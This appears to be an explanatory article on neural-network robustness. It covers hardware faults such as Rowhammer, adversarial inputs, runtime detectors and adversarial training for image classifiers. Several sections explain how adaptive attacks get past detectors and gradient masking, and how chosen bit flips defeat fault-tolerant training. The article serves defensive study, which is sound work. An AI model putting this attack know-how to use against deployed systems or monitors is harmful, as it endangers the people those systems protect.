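# Runtime fault monitoring and adversarial-input detection alongside adversarial training in deployed neural networks

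## Hardware faults, adversarial inputs and runtime monitors

A neural network is a program whose answers depend on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on example data. Engineers then usually freeze the weights and deploy the network on new inputs such as camera frames, medical scans or web pages. Every deployed network makes ordinary mistakes because no training set covers everything. Faults and adversarial inputs can cause further errors. A fault is a change in the hardware that runs the network, or in its stored data, that makes the machine compute something other than what training produced. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that an intact network gets it wrong.

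Developers apply some defences before releasing a network. The best known is adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial inputs paired with their correct labels. Other defences operate while the network is in use. A runtime monitor measures a property of the network or its input and raises an alarm when the measurement leaves its expected range. An input filter transforms the input before the network processes it. Some designs use deliberately inexact arithmetic, whose small errors can disrupt an attacker's carefully chosen changes to the input.

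Monitors are attractive because hardware faults and adversarial inputs can both make a neural network fail without the error message a crashed server would return. In an example from the textbook chapter *Robust AI*, a car's vision system classifies a truck as sky and keeps running.

### Three places where an error can enter

A trained network is a function f(x, w) of an input x, which is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and the stored weights w. The smallest useful example has two inputs and two weights. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products into a score, and answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. With weights (2, −1) and input (1, 1):

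score = 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1, so the answer is "yes".

An error can enter through the input, which later sections cover using this same example. It can also enter through the weights. If the memory bit that holds the sign of the first weight flips, 2 becomes −2 and the score becomes −3. Even when the input and weights are correct, an error can enter through the computation. If the processor returns 0 instead of 2 for the first product, the score is −1. In all three cases the answer changes to "no", and an outside observer can't tell which error caused it.

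An altered input or a momentary error in the computation spoils one answer, but an altered weight stays in memory and affects every later input until someone reloads the weights. For this reason, *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), a study of networks that locate objects in images, injected faults separately into the stored weights and into the intermediate results that pass between layers.

The conclusions a study can support depend on where it assumes faults occur. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) assumes that error-correcting codes protect the memory, that the input is correct, and that faults arise only in the processor's arithmetic units and pipeline registers. Good results under those assumptions don't show how well the method handles altered weights. The paper focuses on deployment because developers usually train a network once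 and then run it repeatedly, so most of the opportunities for a fault come after release.

### Accidental and injected faults

Many faults do no harm. *A survey on Dependable Digital Systems using FPGAs* (2021) describes a chain in which a fault puts part of a system into an incorrect state (an error), the error may spread to other components, and the system fails if the error reaches the service the system provides. But a flipped bit may change a weight so little that the network's answer stays the same, and engineers call such a fault masked.

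Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed both attacks on machine-learning systems and their natural failures, and sorted hardware faults by duration. A transient fault is brief, and typically occurs when a fast proton from cosmic rays, or an alpha particle from impurities in the chip's packaging, deposits enough electric charge to change a stored bit. An intermittent fault comes and goes, often because of small manufacturing differences, ageing or temperature, and is hard to diagnose because it is hard to reproduce. A permanent fault persists, and its standard form is the stuck-at fault, in which a bit always reads 0 (or always reads 1) whatever the system writes to it.

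These labels describe the hardware and can be misleading about a fault's effect on the network. A particle strike does no lasting harm to a memory cell, but the wrong bit remains until something overwrites it, so a transient fault in a weight can corrupt thousands of outputs. *Hardware faults that matter* tested the milder case, in which each transient bit flip was removed after a single image.

All of these faults can happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause them, in which case they are called injected faults. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (Khalid, Hanif and Shafique, 2021) lists variations in supply voltage, electromagnetic interference and heavy-ion radiation as established ways to inject faults into data in memory, the control path and the computing blocks. Voltage glitching is a brief, deliberate disturbance of the supply voltage. Another cause is Rowhammer,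 an effect in ordinary computer memory in which repeated access to one row of cells disturbs the rows next to it. Shafique and colleagues classified Rowhammer under reliability, as an intermittent fault, but also called it a security vulnerability. Both labels fit because the physical effect is the same whether or not anyone intends it.

Khalid and colleagues considered physical access the main opportunity for fault injection, since sensors and small computers now sit in places where anyone can reach them. However, attackers do not always need physical access. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated Rowhammer on the memory of an NVIDIA graphics processor, the usual hardware for running large networks. According to the GPUHammer project page, a malicious user of a shared processor could tamper with another user's data this way, and a single bit flip cut one network's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Error-correcting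 memory can reduce the risk but may lower speed by up to 10%.

If only one bit in a million is critical to a network's answers, a random flip will almost always miss the critical bits, but an attacker who knows the weights will aim for them. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) therefore explicitly excludes deliberate fault injection and limits its claims to random hardware faults. Many fault-tolerance results have the same restriction, and readers who miss it will overrate them.

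### Adversarial inputs and the perturbation budget

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial input. For a classifier f and an input x with true label y, an input x′ is adversarial if the distance ‖x′ − x‖ is small and f(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong label the network should return.

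The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that a given evaluation allows, as measured by a chosen norm. Under the max norm (L∞), no coordinate may change by more than ε. The L2 norm measures straight-line distance, and L0 counts the changed coordinates. To interpret a budget, readers need to know its norm and the scale of the input values.

The two-weight classifier shows how an attacker spends a max-norm budget. To lower the score, move each coordinate against the sign of its weight: the first weight is positive, so reduce the first input, and the second is negative, so raise the second input. The new input is (1 − ε, 1 + ε), and

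score = 2(1 − ε) − (1 + ε) = 1 − 3ε.

With ε = 0.3 the input is (0.7, 1.3), the score is 0.1 and the answer is still "yes". With ε = 0.4 the input is (0.6, 1.4), the score is −0.2 and the answer flips. The threshold is ε = 1/3. For any linear classifier of this kind, it equals the original |score| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, here 1/(2 + 1). The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) contains a construction that moves every coordinate by exactly twice the threshold, which negates the score.

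A change of one third is noticeable, but a much smaller change can be enough when the input has many coordinates. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that if the input has n coordinates and the average absolute weight is m, an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε can shift the score by εmn. The possible shift therefore grows with n even when ε stays fixed. With the toy example's average absolute weight of 1.5, going from 2 coordinates to the 784 pixels of a small image of a handwritten digit raises the possible shift from 3ε to 1,176ε. A score of 1 would then flip at a change of less than 0.001 per pixel. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because real scores also tend to grow with the number of inputs, but the direction is right.

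In one test, a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of normal images and 99% of adversarial ones, in which each pixel was changed by up to ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person can still read digits altered by that much.

Deep networks are not linear overall, so the attacker uses the sign of the gradient instead of the sign of the weights. The gradient measures how the network's error would change as each pixel changes. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the input back within the allowed amount of change. Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step method with ε = 0.25 to make a deep digit-recognition network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, at an average confidence of 97.6%. A monitor that flags only low-confidence predictions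 would have missed most of these errors.

Random noise of the same size is far less dangerous. In the toy example, moving each coordinate up or down by 0.4 gives four possible inputs, and only (0.6, 1.4) flips the answer. With hundreds of coordinates, the effects of random changes largely cancel out. An adversarial input, much like an injected fault, is a worst case that someone searched for.

Real attackers need not keep to the perturbation budget, which is a convention of evaluation. The US standards institute NIST (2025) reports that researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used gradient-based optimisation. A defence that has proved effective at ε = 0.03 may therefore do little against a cropped logo.

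### What the attacker knows

Every robustness figure depends on what the attacker is assumed to know. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the network's internals and can only submit inputs and read the outputs. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the weights and any defence. NIST uses "grey-box" for any partial knowledge in between, but the case that matters for monitors is an attacker who knows the model but not the defence.

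Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, applied a similar scale of attacker knowledge to detectors, the monitors that decide whether an input is adversarial. The least informed attacker has the network but does not know that a detector exists. A better-informed attacker knows the detector's type and training method but not its parameters. The best-informed attacker has full access to both the network and the detector.

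Evaluators assume white-box attackers, even though NIST calls the assumptions very strong, because they test the worst case and because keeping a model secret offers limited protection. Adversarial inputs often transfer, meaning that an input crafted against one network also fools another trained on different data. An attacker without access to the target network can therefore train a substitute, craft an adversarial input against it, and submit that input to the target.

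An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker designs the attack after the defender has fixed every detail of the defence, and gets another turn if the defender then changes something. This standard is stricter than running a list of known attacks. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of newly proposed defences with an adaptive evaluation at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then took thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all with such an evaluation, and circumvented every one using existing techniques. The original evaluators had not tried hard enough to break the defences, and often reused an attack built for an older one.

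Gradient masking is the most common way for a weak defence to pass a weak test. It hides the slope information that standard attacks follow but doesn't remove the adversarial inputs. For example, if the toy classifier returns only "yes" or "no" and conceals the score, its output is flat almost everywhere. An attacker who looks for a slope then finds zero and makes no progress, but the input (0.6, 1.4) still flips the answer.

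Some designers mask gradients on purpose. One of the thirteen defences used units that switch on and off abruptly, so that tiny input changes cause large jumps and the gradients become useless. More often, the masking is a side effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted how one defended network's error varied around an input and found a spiky surface with many false low points where an attack can get stuck. Fixing the defence's random preprocessing to a single choice removed much of the spikiness.

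A common check for gradient masking compares a gradient attack with one that needs no access to the model's gradients. The gradient-free attack has less information, so it should do worse, and if it does better, the gradients are being masked. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs at slightly shifted inputs. SPSA was weaker on all but one type of model, and the paper concluded that this type masks its gradients. A weaker gradient-free attack does not rule out masking, because both attacks can fail for separate reasons. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) therefore recommends a broader check that includes transferred and adaptive attacks. According to the literature review in *Auto-ART* (2026), no single procedure yet covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agent-based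 systems together.

### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor takes a measurement, reduces it to a score, compares the score with a threshold, and triggers a response. An example with all four steps is a detector that Feinman and colleagues proposed and that Carlini and Wagner tested.

The monitor runs the same input through the network 30 times, each time with a different random selection of units switched off (dropout). The score U(x) is the average squared length of the 30 output vectors minus the squared length of their average. If all the outputs agree, U is 0. With only two runs and outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first term would be 1, the second 0.5, and U would be 0.5. The idea is that a normal image keeps its label when parts of the network are switched off, while an adversarial one often loses it. The threshold for the digit images was 0.02. When a detector flags an input,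 the classifier usually gives no prediction, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes.

At that threshold the detector caught 96% of adversarial digits from two older attacks, with under 1% false alarms. It caught 75% from a stronger attack by someone unaware of the detector. Carlini and Wagner then tried an adaptive attack, but the detector still caught 60% on their first attempt. They traced the failure to a poorly scaled objective, rewrote it so that the altered image had to fool many randomised copies of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. The images needed about 80% more distortion than for the undefended network, so the detector did provide some protection. If they had stopped after the first attempt, their published results would have suggested that the detector resists adaptive attack.

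Fault monitors have the same four parts but measure different things, such as a checksum over the weights or the largest value in a layer. They are poor substitutes for detectors of adversarial inputs. Shafique and colleagues mention that Tesla's self-driving computer carries two chips to tolerate faults. Comparing the chips can expose an error in either one, but an adversarial input leads both to the same wrong answer, so the comparison misses it. The response also has to fit the cause. Running the network again corrects a momentary computing error, but it doesn't repair an altered weight, and it gives an attacker who supplied an adversarial input a second chance to succeed.

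Design-time and runtime defenses differ partly in the resources available to them. Training typically takes place on large cloud servers, while the finished network often runs on a small device in a car or a medical wearable, with little spare power or memory. Most of the extra computation for adversarial training happens on the servers, while a monitor that needs 30 runs per input adds that work to the device. But owners can add or replace a monitor without retraining the network, and a monitor can respond to events that training cannot prevent, such as a memory fault two years after release.

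### False alarms and missed attacks

Two rates describe a monitor's performance. The detection rate is the share of real faults or attacks that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that it flags. Carlini and Wagner advise researchers to report both, including at least the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. Accuracy alone can be misleading. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate but misses every attack.

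When attacks are rare, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial and the detector catches 95% of adversarial inputs, then among a million inputs it flags 95 of the 100 adversarial ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 normal ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. For false alarms to roughly equal true ones, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a hundredth of the rate at which Carlini and Wagner suggest comparing detectors.

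The ratio of true to false alarms depends heavily on where the detector is placed. In NIST's phishing case, 100 of the 4,600 uncertain samples were adversarial. If the same hypothetical detector ran only on these samples, it would raise 95 true alarms and 45 false ones. This assumes that its error rates hold on borderline inputs, which is optimistic.

The 5% miss rate also matters more when attackers can retry. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, twenty attempts give a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than that.

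The burden of a false alarm depends on the response. If the monitor reruns the network after each alarm, 10,094 alarms in a million inputs add about 1% to the computation. If an analyst spends two minutes on each alarm, the reviews take 336 hours, nearly all of it spent on normal inputs.

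## What adversarial training protects and what it leaves open

Ordinary training looks for weights that make a network's average error on the training examples small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small even after an attacker has made the most damaging change to each example that the perturbation budget allows. Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, write this goal as a min-max objective. With x for the input, y for its correct label and w for the weights, it reads:

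minimise over w: the average over all (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ, w), y) ]

Here δ is the change to the input, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker chooses δ to raise the loss, and the developer chooses the weights w to lower it.

### One training step

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between two approximate steps. The first step holds the weights fixed and runs an attack such as PGD on each image in a small batch to find a change that raises the loss. The second holds the altered images fixed, computes how the loss on them depends on each weight, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Every update changes which inputs are worst, so developers can't prepare the adversarial inputs in advance, and the training program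 must run a new attack on the updated weights for each batch.

*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* gives typical settings for handwritten digits. The PGD attack takes 40 steps of size 0.01 within a budget of 0.3 and keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. Thirty steps in one direction would reach the edge of the budget, leaving ten for changes of direction. The weight update uses the mean of the losses on the original and altered images. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training step, so adversarial training takes roughly forty times the computation of ordinary training.

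One step of adversarial training on the two-weight classifier can be worked out by hand. With weights (2, −1), input (1, 1) and ε = 0.4, the worst altered input is, as before, (0.6, 1.4), which scores −0.2. When the correct answer is "yes", a standard loss is log(1 + e^(−score)). A gradient step of size 1 on this loss adds 0.55 × (0.6, 1.4) to the weights, making them about (2.33, −0.23). The second weight changes more because the attacker raised the second input. The original input now scores 2.10, and the lowest score the attacker can reach within the budget is 1.08, so the answer stays "yes".

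The weights (2, 0) are close to that result and simpler to check. They give the original input a score of 2. The attacker can lower the score only through the first input, so the worst case is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The change needed to flip the answer rises from 1/3 to 1. The amount by which the attacker can lower the score grows with the sum of the absolute weights, so training keeps a weight only if it helps the classifier more than it helps the attacker.

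That rule can make the classifier wrong on inputs nobody has tampered with. Suppose the input (0.4, 1) should get the answer "no". The original weights correctly score it at 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, while the adversarially trained weights (2, 0) score it at 0.8 and get it wrong. The second coordinate held real information, but a change of 0.07 per coordinate would have overturned the original classifier's correct answer. Adversarial training discarded that information to make the classifier more stable on other inputs.

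The quality of the inner attack also matters. To save computation, some developers replace the 40 steps with a single one. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for a large image classifier trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Robust accuracy was 61.58% at a budget of 4/255, which allows changes of up to 4 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, but 0.00% at 12/255. The network had learned to resist only the one-step attack and not stronger ones, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. At 16/255, robust accuracy was again 0.00% but clean accuracy was 74.61%, so a developer who tested only on unaltered images would have had no warning.

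### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on a network's true robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower it. In the same tests, a network trained with a modified one-step method at 8/255 scored 51.31% against 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% against AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that has become the usual benchmark, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail.

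Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and maximize different losses. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that flips the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients, which helps to expose gradient masking. The evaluator has no settings to tune, so two laboratories that test the same network should get nearly the same figure if both run all four attacks on all the images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, describing it as much less effective than the others, and tested only a quarter of the images. Its figures were about half a point above the official ones, so a lead of that size between two papers is weak evidence that one network is more robust.

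The official figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests submitted networks with AutoAttack on fixed datasets and perturbation budgets. Its organisers count more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and started the leaderboard because it was unclear which of the methods worked. They accept that adaptive attacks can reveal more, but say these take a great deal of time and can't be standardised. They therefore restrict entries to keep out defences that merely make gradient attacks ineffective, and publish a lower figure whenever someone finds a stronger attack.

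For adversarially trained networks this is a reasonable compromise. The whole defence is in the weights, so a white-box attack on the network already accounts for it. A separate detector or filter gives the attacker another component to study, but AutoAttack was built to attack only a classifier.

### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report the new network's clean and robust accuracy but not how an ordinary network would have scored. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 models from the leaderboard. The models fall into four tracks, each with its own dataset and budget. CIFAR-100 has small images like those in CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes.

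| Track and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to ordinary model, same or similar architecture | Gap, exact architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 points | −7.92 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 points | −4.04 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, max norm, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 points | −13.96 points (10 models) |
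| ImageNet, max norm, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points | −8.52 points (30 models) |

The gap in the last column is the more trustworthy of the two. For 94 of the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design and used a related design instead. The substitution made little difference on CIFAR-10 but inflated the gap on CIFAR-100. The gaps are also biased downward because about a quarter of the models in the two larger CIFAR tracks trained on extra data that many of the ordinary networks didn't have. All the ordinary accuracies come from earlier publications, each with its own training recipe, so the gaps are accurate to within a point or two at best.

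Averages over models from 2018 to 2024 also make adversarial training look worse than it now is. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 60.25% for those published in 2020 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, a very large network modified after training with MeanSparse, has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best ordinary model has 99.50% clean accuracy, but undefended networks typically score close to zero under AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-100 model still has only 75.13% clean and 44.78% robust accuracy.

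The 75.28% appears to be the highest robust accuracy yet for CIFAR-10 at this budget. The closest result, from 2025, comes from a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy for it. On the 10,000 test images, the transformer gets about 216 more clean images right and 31 fewer attacked ones, so it is the better network to deploy unless attacks are common. Rankings also vary with the leaderboard snapshot. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranks a different large network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, first on CIFAR-10.

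Researchers still disagree about why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. One view is that the trade-off is inherent, because some of the information that helps on clean images is too fragile to rely on, as in the toy example. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues that supports this view, and later work that argues robustness and clean accuracy can be reconciled.

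At least some of the loss seems to come from a shortage of data. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on different mixtures of real images and images from a diffusion model, which generates new images resembling the originals. With only real images, the transformer reached 77.16% accuracy on clean images and 56.85% against a 40-step PGD attack. When nine tenths of the images were synthetic, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%. A fixed trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness would not allow both to rise. Transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so other networks may gain less.

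Another part of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training may bring no gain in robustness. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from the common explanation that a network needs a more complicated decision boundary to keep the label constant around every training image, and that such a boundary generalises less well. Wang and colleagues identified the training images closest to the boundary, whose predicted label changed under a perturbation a tenth of the usual size. Weakening the attack on these images during training hardly changed the final robustness, and a suitable weaker setting improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on the remaining images seriously reduced robustness. Earlier methods differ in how they treat such borderline images, and some give them more weight instead of less. The test covered only one mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, so it suggests a way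 to reduce the accuracy loss but doesn't settle what causes it.

### Other kinds and sizes of change

The min-max objective includes only the loss from perturbations within the budget. In the toy example, the weights (2, 0) offer no guarantee once the attacker can change a coordinate by 1.

Developers can train for a larger budget, but this lowers both clean and robust accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that the modified one-step method had 89.02% clean and 76.14% robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255, but 58.43% and 25.89% at 16/255. A large enough budget makes robust classification impossible. When pixel values range from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same mid-grey square, so no classifier can tell them apart.

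The kind of change matters at least as much. An attacker limited by the max norm may change every pixel slightly, while another might change only a few pixels, each by any amount. In the toy example, weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) both score 2 on the original input and have the same worst case under the max norm, 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.2, so max-norm training on this example doesn't favor either pair. But if an attacker of the second type can set one of the two inputs to zero, weights (2, 0) fail, because erasing the first input leaves a score of 0. Weights (1, 1) still score 1 with either input erased, so they still answer "yes".

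*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that change at most 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels. Under the strongest attack, a transformer trained against max-norm changes kept about 7% robust accuracy, a network trained against L2 changes kept about 6%, and a network trained on few-pixel changes kept about 32%. The last network has a different architecture, so not all of the difference is due to training, but a gap of 25 points is hard to explain without it. That network's result also depended heavily on the attack, as some weaker attacks left it above 75%.

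A developer can train a network on several kinds of change at once, but only on kinds that someone has thought of and can write down as a constraint. Real attackers can easily make other changes, such as the cropped and blurred logos on the phishing pages.

A broader hope is that a network trained to ignore tiny changes will also categorize images as people do, and so resist unfamiliar manipulations. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. They searched an image generator's output for 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, for example with one labeling a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

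Each of the four classifiers matched individual people's choices about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%, while the majority of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The four classifiers had to average 50%, because whenever two classifiers disagree and a person picks one of their two labels, exactly one classifier matches the person. A more informative comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training evidently leaves much of the difference between human and machine categories in place, and each difference could allow an attack that no norm describes.

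### Faults in adversarially trained networks

The min-max objective also doesn't account for changes to the weights after training. In the toy example, a fault that holds the first weight at zero turns (2, 0) into (0, 0), and the classifier outputs "no". The same fault turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), which still gives a score of 1 and outputs "yes". Both weight pairs are equally robust to max-norm input changes, so input robustness doesn't guarantee fault tolerance. Adversarial training may still help or harm fault tolerance in practice, and two studies have examined its effect.

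The more direct test is *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, from August 2026. It used networks with three convolutional layers to classify images from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. To simulate stuck-at-zero faults, the researchers set a random tenth of the active weights to zero, measured accuracy, and repeated this with more weights, up to 80%. Adversarially trained networks began to lose clean accuracy at lower fault rates than ordinary ones, and the gap between them became noticeable after 20% faults.

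Without faults, the adversarially trained network had 98.35% clean accuracy and 91.17% accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.3. At 40% faults these fell to 70.41% and 60.47%, and at 80% accuracy was at chance level. These figures are averages over five runs, and the standard deviation of clean accuracy at 40% faults was 31 points. Some networks lost little accuracy while others lost much of it, depending on which weights the faults hit. The researchers therefore present their results as showing the direction of the effect, not its size. The adversarially trained networks also had five more passes through the data than the ordinary ones, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the adversarial images from that of longer training.

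The study also tested pruning, which removes the weights with the smallest absolute values to save memory. Five runs showed no sign that pruned networks suffer more from each lost weight than unpruned ones. At 40% faults, networks with 40% of their weights pruned averaged 93.60% clean accuracy, better than the unpruned networks, and networks with 80% pruned averaged 72.36%, about the same as the unpruned networks.

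Duddu and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2019 with CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the original and the altered image. When they raised the share of parameters stuck at zero from 50% to 90%, the adversarially trained network lost 26.93 points of accuracy, compared with 1.14 points for the comparison network.

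However, the comparison network was trained with a penalty on large weights (Tikhonov regularisation), a long-established way to improve fault tolerance. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training is worse for fault tolerance than a method suited to that purpose. It doesn't show that adversarial training does harm compared with ordinary training. The experiment also measures the drop only from 50% onwards, which leaves out whatever each network had already lost by then.

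Duddu and colleagues compared adversarial with ordinary training indirectly, using the gap between a network's accuracy on training images and on test images. A wide gap means that the network has fitted its training data too closely, which earlier research links to poor fault tolerance. On CIFAR-10 the gap was 9.26 points for the ordinary network and 17.22 for the adversarially trained one. On FashionMNIST the two gaps were almost equal, at 8.60 and 8.83 points for one architecture and 8.01 and 8.86 for the other. With a smaller budget of ε = 2/255, the adversarially trained network's gap on CIFAR-10 was 8.19 points, below the ordinary network's, so by this measure adversarial training does harm only when it is heavy.

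The two papers explain the effect differently. The 2026 study suggests that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the data and that faults push it back. This could explain a loss of robust accuracy, but not why accuracy on unaltered images falls sooner than in an ordinary network, whose boundary was closer to begin with. Duddu and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks rely heavily on a few large weights, so losing one does more damage. On CIFAR-10, they found that the adversarially trained network's weights were about four times as spread out as the regularised network's. That fits the contrast between (2, 0) and (1, 1), but spread is a rough measure, because shrinking all of a network's weights together reduces it without making the network more tolerant of faults.

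The two studies give fair reason to think that adversarial training doesn't protect against faults, and some reason to think it makes their effects worse. Both used small networks and simulated faults at rates far above those of functioning memory hardware. Neither tested flipping a high-order bit, which can make a weight much larger instead of removing it.

### Training against bit errors

Developers can train a network to tolerate faults, much as adversarial training prepares it for altered inputs. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, did this for chips that save energy by running their memory below its rated voltage. Bit errors increase exponentially as the voltage falls. Common error-correcting codes are not enough, because they repair only one error per word, and if 1% of bits are wrong, 13.5% of 64-bit words contain two or more.

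Their training step first rounds the weights to 8-bit integers, as the chip would store them. It then flips each bit with a fixed probability p, computes the loss with both the clean and the damaged weights, and uses both gradients to update an undamaged, full-precision copy of the weights. The flips start only after the network has learned the basics, because flipping bits from the beginning can prevent it from learning at all.

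Two simpler measures provide much of the protection. The first is to round weights when converting them to integers, instead of cutting off the fraction, and to store them in an unsigned format. This left the error on clean weights almost unchanged but lowered the error at a 0.5% flip rate from 24.76% to 11.28%. The second is weight clipping, which prevents any weight from exceeding a set size during training. In the toy example, a limit of 1 rules out the weights (2, 0), and the highest score still available for the input (1, 1) comes from the weights (1, 1), which survive the loss of either one. Similarly, a clipped network can reach a confident answer only by adding up many moderate weights. Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation by training a clipped network to be less confident. As they expected, most of the benefit disappeared, and the error at a 1% flip rate rose from 13.08%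 to 29.40%.

With careful rounding alone, the CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified 32.05% of test images when 1% of its bits were flipped at random (roughly 440,000 bits in a network of 5.5 million weights). Clipping each layer separately reduced this error to 7.04%, and adding random bit errors during training reduced it further to 6.36%. With intact weights, the final network's error was 4.62%, compared with 4.32% for the version without clipping or bit-error training. The method saved about 20% of the memory's energy and reduced accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

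As with adversarial inputs, what the network can withstand depends on its training examples. Stutz and colleagues also trained a network on one fixed pattern of errors, as earlier work had done after measuring the faulty cells of a particular chip. At a 2.5% flip rate, its error was 7.41% on that pattern and 61.59% on random patterns. Networks trained on random errors did well on patterns measured from two real chips, one of which had faults clustered along columns. Their error was between 5% and 10%.

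Bit flips chosen by an attacker are harder to resist than random ones. Stutz and colleagues also wrote a min-max objective for this case, in which the inner attack flips up to a set number of bits, at most one per weight. Against 320 chosen flips, the network with careful rounding alone misclassified 91.18% of images, no better than guessing. Clipping lowered the error to 60.76%, training on random flips to 33.86%, and training on chosen flips to 26.22%. The success of training on random flips is surprising, because training on random noise does little against adversarial inputs. A likely reason is that the random version exposed the network to about 880,000 flips at a time, while the attacker had only a few hundred.

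Flipping 640 chosen bits, out of some 44 million, overcame the protection, and every version failed on more than three quarters of the images. On TinyImageNet, a harder set with more classes, 240 flips were enough to defeat all of them. The evaluation was thorough, with 80 restarts of the attack, but the same team designed both the attack and the defence. Given the history of defences against adversarial inputs, it seems worth waiting for an independent team to test this one.

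Training a network with errors in its weights can still leave it vulnerable to errors elsewhere. Flipping 0.5% of the bits in such a network's intermediate results raised its error rate to 19.83%. Training with errors in weights, inputs and intermediate results together helped, but nearly doubled the error rate on an undamaged system, from 4.62% to 9.16%.

Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, studied such errors when radiation causes them during computation. Fault-aware training flips a set number of randomly chosen bits across the whole network on every forward pass, in the inputs and outputs of layers as well as in the weights. When accuracy was allowed to fall by one percentage point, a small digit classifier trained this way withstood over 50% more faults than a conventionally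 trained one, and a larger CIFAR-10 network withstood three times as many. The training did not change accuracy in the absence of faults.

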